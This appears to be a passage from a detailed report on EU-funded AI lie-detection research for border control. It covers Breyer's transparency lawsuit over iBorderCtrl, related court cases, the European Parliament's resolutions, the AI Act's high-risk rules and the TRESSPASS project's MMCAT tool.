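The press release headline "Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research" is fair for the lawsuit as a whole. REA had at first offered Breyer very little, and without the case he would probably not have obtained the general parts of the ethics and legal reports. But the headline is misleading about the appeal, which added no documents to those he had already won. The press release does say that the Court refused to lift the redactions, for lack of "special urgency".

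Breyer also claims three principles for future EU surveillance research:

- An agency may withhold only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project as trade secrets, not all information about it.
- The results of a project are not automatically trade secrets.
- The public can have a right of access even while a project is still running.

These three limits on secrecy are useful, but they probably come more from the 2021 judgment than from the appeal. The first two concern what counts as commercially sensitive, which Breyer had stopped contesting by 2022, and De Bandt mentions none of the three in its account of the Court's findings. ARTICLE 19 also lists them, in nearly the same words as Breyer.

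ARTICLE 19 nevertheless treated the judgment as a defeat. It said that the Court had "failed to recognise the importance of transparency and democratic oversight" for publicly funded projects that threaten rights, and that nothing justified postponing debate until a technology is deployed. This is the more accurate account of the result, because Breyer had asked for the passages about iBorderCtrl's own risks and legality and did not get them.

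His third principle is also narrower than it seems. An applicant can obtain documents from an ongoing project where no exception applies to them. The courts accepted that the public could wait for the results where the exception did apply, and it covered the material Breyer most wanted. The gain he can fairly claim from the appeal itself is the correction of the two errors, which his press release does not mention.

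### The end of contractual secrecy

Based on the project's original dates, the confidentiality clause in the grant agreement expired on 31 August 2023, a week before the appeal judgment. Extending the project could have changed the expiry date, but the project ended in 2019 as planned.

The expiry could not have made the appeal succeed, because EU courts judge a refusal on the law and facts at the time of the decision, in this case January 2019. It also did not automatically make the documents public, since the commercial-interests exception applies independently of the contract. Under Article 4(7) of Regulation 1049/2001, an exception applies only as long as the document's content justifies it. The normal maximum is 30 years, but protection of commercial interests can continue beyond that.

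A new request would still have a better chance than the old one. The EU General Court noted in 2021 that an institution that receives a new request must examine whether changes in the law or the facts have made its earlier refusal unjustified. REA had pointed to this possibility in its defence. An applicant could now argue that the contractual secrecy has ended and that the technical information has aged.

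In *Baumeister* (C-15/16, 2018), a case about financial supervision, the Court of Justice held that business information at least five years old is normally no longer secret, unless the party relying on its secrecy shows that it is still essential to a firm's commercial position. All the deliverables in Breyer's case are more than five years old. REA could reply that *Baumeister* concerned different legislation, and that a patented technology may keep its value for longer. The consortium members would have to explain how disclosure could still harm them.

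A request for the reports on the pilots would have an even better chance, because they were not among the deliverables in Breyer's case and the request would not have to overcome the 2019 refusal. The error rates would be a good test of Breyer's claim that project results are not automatically trade secrets, since a percentage reveals very little about how a system works.

It is unclear whether anyone has made such a request since August 2023. Breyer's overview links to his original request and to documents given to the German public broadcaster ZDF, but it gives no date for the ZDF documents and mentions no second request by him. REA evidently did not publish the reports on the pilots when the contractual period ended, since AlgorithmWatch still lacked them more than a year later.

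### Later cases on the same exception

Two later judgments suggest what a new applicant would have to show. The March 2024 judgment in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) concerned two non-profit organisations that had asked the Commission for European safety standards on chemical toys and chemistry sets. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including copyright, and the General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice of the EU annulled both the General Court's judgment and the Commission's refusal.

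The Court's reasoning was specific to the documents, which were harmonised standards. These are technical specifications that private bodies write at the Commission's request, and products that follow them are legally presumed to meet EU safety requirements. The Court held that their legal effects made the standards part of EU law, and that there was an overriding public interest in people being able to find out what the law is.

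The other case, T-623/22, concerned data on BioNTech's vaccine that the European Medicines Agency had withheld. BioNTech had submitted the data for a conditional marketing authorisation, which lets a medicine be sold before all the usual data are available. Mondaq's *Technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed on request* reports that the General Court upheld the refusal because the applicant had not shown an overriding public interest. The information still withheld was limited, technical and mainly of value to competitors. An appeal followed (C-38/26 P).

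The results differed because of whether the public needed the particular information withheld, not because of the subject's importance, since far more people had received the vaccine than would ever use a chemistry set. In the toy case, the documents helped to determine people's legal rights and duties, whereas the remaining vaccine data would mostly have helped rivals learn how a product was made or tested.

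iBorderCtrl's documents fall between the two. They bind nobody, so *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply directly, and the system architecture resembles the vaccine data in its value to competitors. The passages on false positives and discrimination are different, because travellers and lawmakers have at least as much use for them as a rival company does. A request limited to those passages and to the pilots' error rates would therefore be stronger than Breyer's original request for the whole file.

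## The European Parliament's criticism and the AI Act's rules

While Breyer's first case was before the General Court, the European Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) was preparing a report on how police and courts use artificial intelligence. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, drafted it. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* names Breyer as the group's shadow rapporteur, the member who negotiates the text on its behalf. LIBE adopted the report on 29 June 2021 by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, and sent it to the full Parliament.

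### The 2021 resolution

The European Parliament adopted the non-binding resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* on 6 October 2021 by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. According to Fair Trials' *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI*, members left the civil liberties committee's (LIBE) text unchanged.

In paragraph 31, Parliament expresses "strong concern over research projects financed under Horizon 2020 that deploy artificial intelligence" at external borders, and gives iBorderCtrl as its example. It describes the project as a "smart lie-detection system" that profiles travellers through a webcam interview and an analysis of 38 microgestures.

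In the same paragraph, Parliament also asks the Commission to ban the processing of biometric data for law enforcement where this leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces, and to enforce the ban through legal action against member states if necessary. It further asks the Commission to end EU funding for biometric research that is likely to result in indiscriminate mass surveillance in public spaces. Neither demand fits iBorderCtrl very well, because travellers were supposed to do its interview at home.

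Others described the passage in stronger terms. Paulic, in *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*, wrote that, in LIBE's view, lie detectors at external borders should not exist. CDE Almería's *Use of artificial intelligence by the police* reproduces a Parliament press release in which members say that iBorderCtrl "should be discontinued". The resolution contains no such sentence, and the project had ended two years earlier. Breyer's website reports only that Parliament expressed "concern", which is closer to the resolution's wording. He told the press that "we have achieved the breakthrough", referring to mass surveillance by the police.

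Some less noticed parts of the resolution are more relevant to Breyer's case. The European Parliament called the scientific validity of "affect recognition" contested, citing cameras that detect eye movements as an example. It warned that even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alerts than correct ones. It also wanted police and judicial authorities to disclose the false positive and false negative rates of the tools they use, and to buy only systems that independent auditors can examine. A disclosure rule would have given the public the kind of figures Breyer could not obtain, but only for tools in use, not for research projects.

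*MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021) reported that most of the opposition came from the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, which voted against the resolution with seven exceptions. Some of its members had first tried to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*. In the debate, the Belgian member Tom Vandenkendelaere warned against rejecting useful applications of AI along with harmful ones. Commissioner Johansson gave technology some of the credit for the quick arrest of suspects in the murder of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries, and denied that Europe had to choose between fundamental rights and human lives.

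These objections concerned facial recognition and police work in general. Rogal does not quote anyone defending lie detectors, so the vote is weak evidence of what either side thought about them.

### Lie detection in the drafting of the AI Act

The binding rules are in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act bans a few uses and classes others as "high-risk", which are allowed if the provider and the user meet certain requirements. Four texts led to the present rules on border lie detectors.

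| Text | Emotion recognition | "Polygraphs" and similar tools in migration |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No ban; high-risk in policing and migration; elsewhere a duty to inform people | High-risk |
| Council position, December 2022 | As in the proposal | High-risk |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education; high-risk elsewhere | High-risk, if other law permits them |
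| Final text, 2024 | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere | High-risk, if other law permits them |

The Commission put lie detectors on the high-risk list two months before LIBE's vote and eight months before the General Court's judgment, so neither can have prompted that decision. But campaigners used the case to argue for stricter rules. On the day of the judgment, EDRi said the Act would fail unless it drew "lines in the sand" against practices like iBorderCtrl.

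LIBE and the internal market committee prepared Parliament's position together. Computer Weekly's *MEPs vote in raft of amendments to EU AI Act* (2023) reports that the two committees voted overwhelmingly to ban several systems, including emotion recognition in border management. The full Parliament adopted the position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The majority was much larger than for the 2021 resolution, but border technology was again a small part of a long text.

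Even Parliament's version might not have stopped a system like iBorderCtrl. It banned AI that infers emotions at borders but left polygraphs on the high-risk list. The maker of a lie detector could have argued that its software infers deception, which is not an emotion, and the two provisions together would have supported that reading. Opponents could have replied that the tool works only if lying produces emotional or mental strain that shows in the face. iBorderCtrl's developers had a fairly good answer, since their network learned combinations of movements without naming any emotion.

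The argument became irrelevant to borders when the European Parliament gave up its proposed ban on emotion recognition there in negotiations with the Council. Parliament approved the final text of the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### The final rules

The published AI Act (European Union, 2024) classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities intend to use them "as polygraphs or similar tools" in migration, asylum and border control, "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law. The Act therefore does not itself authorise the use of lie detectors, and a government would still need a legal basis in another law, as the iBorderCtrl consortium had foreseen in its communication plan.

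The European Commission has since published examples of what the entry covers. Its *Migration, asylum and border control management* describes a border guard questioning a traveller at an airport while software analyses the traveller's words and behaviour and gives the guard a "supplementary credibility indicator". That system is high-risk even though the guard conducts the interview and makes the decision. Software that only transcribes or translates the interview falls outside the entry. A tool that improves the recording or marks points on the face can also avoid the high-risk rules, as long as it neither produces nor implies a judgment about deception.

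Judging by these examples, several other parts of iBorderCtrl would also be high-risk, including its search for people hidden in vehicles and its risk score, because guards would use the score to decide whom to check more closely.

### iBorderCtrl under the AI Act, as research

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

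If iBorderCtrl were repeated, it could hardly rely on the first exemption for the whole project, because the consortium told REA it hoped to move on to "real products on the market". The second exemption would cover its laboratory work, including an experiment like the one with 32 volunteers and a packed suitcase. It might also cover the pilots, depending on how the consortium ran them.

The General Court left open who took part in the pilots, which would determine which of the AI Act's rules applied. If only project staff took the test in a simulated crossing, as REA and Johansson said, the exemption would probably apply. If travellers took it at a working border, as The Intercept and Warin reported, the consortium would have been testing in real-world conditions. For such tests of high-risk systems, Article 60 requires the tester to have a plan approved by the national supervisory authority,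 normally to obtain informed consent, and to be able to disregard or reverse the system's output.

Consent would remain a difficult issue, because a traveller who agrees to an interview while a uniformed officer holds her passport may worry about what happens if she refuses, even if participation is officially voluntary.

### iBorderCtrl under the AI Act, in use

Once a border authority used the system for real checks on travellers, the high-risk rules would apply in full. The provider would have to manage the system's risks, train it on sufficiently representative data and state its accuracy in the instructions for use, including for particular groups of people where appropriate. The authority would have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, assign competent staff to oversee it and tell travellers that AI was helping to make a decision about them.

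The prototype would have had difficulty meeting these requirements because its training sample was small and unbalanced. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum, so it would not automatically rule out a system that misjudged a quarter of honest travellers. Much would depend on how strictly the supervisory authority interpreted "appropriate".

The public would learn less than the authorities. Providers must enter high-risk systems in an EU database that is mostly public, but Article 49 puts the entries for migration and border control in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers would have to state error rates, which is an improvement on iBorderCtrl, but only in instructions written for the border authority. A journalist who wanted them would probably have to request documents, much as Breyer did.

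These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include border control. Until then, a country whose law allowed lie detectors could introduce one without meeting the high-risk requirements, although it would still have to comply with data protection law and respect fundamental rights.

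### TRESSPASS

Work on the idea continued in a larger project called TRESSPASS, which Breyer describes as a follow-up to iBorderCtrl. According to AlgorithmWatch's *TRESSPASS*, it ran from June 2018 to November 2021 and received about 7.9 million euros from Horizon 2020. It drew on iBorderCtrl's results and shared some of its members, including European Dynamics, which had coordinated iBorderCtrl. The two projects overlapped by more than a year.

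TRESSPASS studied "risk-based" border checks, in which authorities gather information about travellers before and during their journeys, then check some lightly and others thoroughly. One of its 17 components was the Multi-Modal Communication Analysis Tool, or MMCAT. The Dutch research institute TNO built it with the company VicarVision, partly from VicarVision's existing product FaceReader.

Unlike iBorderCtrl's detector, MMCAT had no avatar and would have been used only on travellers whom earlier screening had marked as a possible serious threat. A trained guard asked the questions while a camera and a microphone recorded posture, head movements and small facial expressions, and saw the resulting indicators on a screen. *Technologische ondersteuning van interviews in TRESSPASS*, which TNO wrote in 2026 after questions from journalists, says that MMCAT produced no automatic scores or thresholds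 that led directly to action.

TNO also says it avoided the name "lie detector" because MMCAT did not detect lies. Two deception researchers disagreed when journalists described the tool to them. In Investico's *Verantwoording onderzoek AI aan de Europese buitengrens*, Bruno Verschuere of the University of Amsterdam defines a lie detector as a test that uses a signal or measurement to tell truth from lying, and says MMCAT was clearly one. Bennett Kleinberg of Tilburg University agrees that it had the same purpose as a lie detector.

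The researchers' argument is stronger. TNO itself says the team used a card-game experiment to choose which behaviours to measure, partly for how strongly each one indicated lying. The label may also matter less in law than TNO's explanation suggests. If MMCAT gave guards clues to a traveller's truthfulness, it would closely resemble the Commission's airport example. If it only gave them clues to the traveller's emotions, it would be an emotion recognition system, which is also high-risk.

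During the project, TRESSPASS reasoned that the Act might not restrict such tools, because it exempts national security and border checks partly serve that purpose. TNO puts this argument cautiously, but it is weak because the exemption covers systems that authorities use *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. Border guards also enforce ordinary immigration and customs rules, and if every border check counted as national security, the Act's high-risk entry for border control would apply to very little.

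### The evidence from TRESSPASS

TNO defends the science with a more careful theory than iBorderCtrl's. It accepts that no behaviour means the same thing in everyone and that scientists are right to doubt a fully automatic lie detector. It argues that the main evidence should be what people say, supplemented by their physical behaviour. It also argues that many critics overlook the possibility of comparing a person's behaviour with how that person normally behaves, known as a personal baseline. This comparison might make a gesture informative about one person even if it reveals nothing about people in general.

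This is a reasonable hypothesis, but TRESSPASS did not test it. TNO says the card-game experiment used no personal baselines and that the project did not study how to create them at the scale of a border. The project did not study interview strategies either, although TNO considers them essential.

The project examined the narrower question of whether border guards would find such a tool useful. The Dutch pilot dealt only with irregular migration and did not use MMCAT because the team thought it disproportionate to such a minor threat. The Polish and Greek pilots used it on volunteers who had given explicit consent, and the guards responded positively. Their approval does not show that the tool works, and a screen full of measurements may well make interviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

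Outsiders cannot check whether MMCAT worked. TNO says it is not allowed to disclose the tool's indicators or its security performance, because EU guidelines call for classifying reports on how key devices and completed systems perform in simulated environments. It considered writing a separate scientific paper but decided this would add too little to the project's 25 public documents. This security restriction would probably be harder to overcome than the commercial secrecy at issue in Breyer's case, because Regulation 1049/2001 protects public security without any exception for an overriding public interest.

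The ethics review had mixed results. VicarVision had proposed six datasets for a different component, which looked for unusual walking patterns. The largest dataset showed more than 9,000 people, mostly filmed in public places without their consent. The ethics team objected, and the consortium made new recordings at a Dutch airport. For MMCAT, developers had used videos of American criminal trials in which the faces of witnesses and defendants were recognisable. AlgorithmWatch found that the developers had already finished using the videos by the time the project discussed this problem.

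In its 2021 plan for exploiting its results, which AlgorithmWatch obtained in redacted form, the consortium estimated that a product could reach the market in three to four years. It named questioning court witnesses as an alternative use. TNO says nobody developed MMCAT further after the project.

### Current use and funding

The tool returned to the news in 2026, when the Dutch liberal member of Parliament Raquel García Hermida-van der Walle asked the Commission about it. Bonini (2026), in *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut*, reported the exchange and described machines supplied to border guards. TNO's account contradicts this, and there is no public evidence that any EU border authority now uses an AI lie detector. However, the public could not rule this out by checking the AI Act's database, because of its secure section.

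Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for migration, replied that "funding research does not imply their deployment" and that the Commission had never funded projects "specifically developing 'lie detectors'" for border checks. The second claim is true only if "specifically" is read narrowly, since the EU paid for all of iBorderCtrl, including the lie detector.

García Hermida-van der Walle had attributed MMCAT to Horizon Europe, but the money came from its predecessor, Horizon 2020. TNO knows of no Horizon Europe project that has continued work on MMCAT or similar lie detection. Research on related border technology continues. Investico counted 33 EU-funded projects on borders and migration with Dutch participants, and asked the coordinators of five for their risk indicators and algorithms. Only one replied, and it refused for security reasons.

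### The case for a ban

ARTICLE 19 wants a complete ban on emotion recognition, which it considers pseudoscientific and incompatible with human rights. Breyer says people who know software is monitoring them for conspicuous behaviour will try not to attract attention. He also says stressed or tired travellers would suffer most.

The high-risk rules do not fully answer these objections. They require documentation, oversight and better training data, which can improve a tool that measures something real. But if faces contain no reliable sign of lying, a system that meets these requirements would still wrongly flag honest people. Travellers would also find it hard to object, because they need the officer's permission to enter and may not know what result the software gave. Border authorities would lose little from a ban if the technology does not work.

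A ban on using emotion recognition would do more harm if the technology later improved, although Parliament could then change the law. Extending the ban to research into its use is harder to justify. ARTICLE 19 calls such research a "huge waste of money", which is understandable given iBorderCtrl's record. But critics would also use independent experiments to show that a commercial product fails.

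### The case for regulated use

The Council kept lie detectors on the high-risk list, which leaves each country free to decide whether to permit them. Supporters can point out that border guards already judge travellers' honesty, often by instinct, which nobody can audit. TNO argues that explicit risk indicators are easier to check for bias than those guards learn from experience. It also notes that an interview at the border does not need the certainty of a criminal trial, and that a modestly helpful tool might be worth having when the suspected threat is terrorism.

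This is a good argument for testing guards' judgments and recording the reasons for them. It supports lie detectors only if they do better than the guards, and neither iBorderCtrl nor TRESSPASS published a comparison. Testing only suspects would produce fewer false positives because fewer honest people would be tested, and a larger share of those tested might be lying. But a wrong result could have more serious consequences for people already under suspicion.

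### The case for continued research

The Commission holds that Europe should study such tools under ethics review and decide later whether to use them. Brunner said EU-funded research had given "a better understanding of the limitations and reliability" of the technologies and allowed the Commission to draw policy conclusions. TNO adds that governments need people who can assess what foreign companies offer them.

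Of the three positions, this one is the strongest in principle, but its record is the most disappointing. Two projects that together received more than 12 million euros in EU funding have published no error rates from their pilots. If the Commission learned anything about reliability from them, travellers and other researchers would benefit from knowing it too. AlgorithmWatch's *No Access to Border Tech*, which draws on a review of more than 20 projects, proposes lowering the legal threshold for an overriding public interest. Making grants conditional on publishing error rates would be simpler and would not require anyone to go to court.

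Breyer wants the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency to assess each research objective before the Commission invites bids. He also wants civil liberties groups, criminologists and victims' associations to have seats on the bodies that advise on funding, and the law to rule out developing technology for closer surveillance of citizens.

Border authorities currently have more influence over these choices. Statewatch's *Automating authority* reports that Frontex, the EU's border agency, helps set research priorities for Horizon Europe. In 2026 the agency published what it wants from the 2028 to 2034 funding period, including biometrics and AI, according to Biometric Update's *Frontex sets biometrics, AI research agenda for Horizon Europe 2028-2034*.
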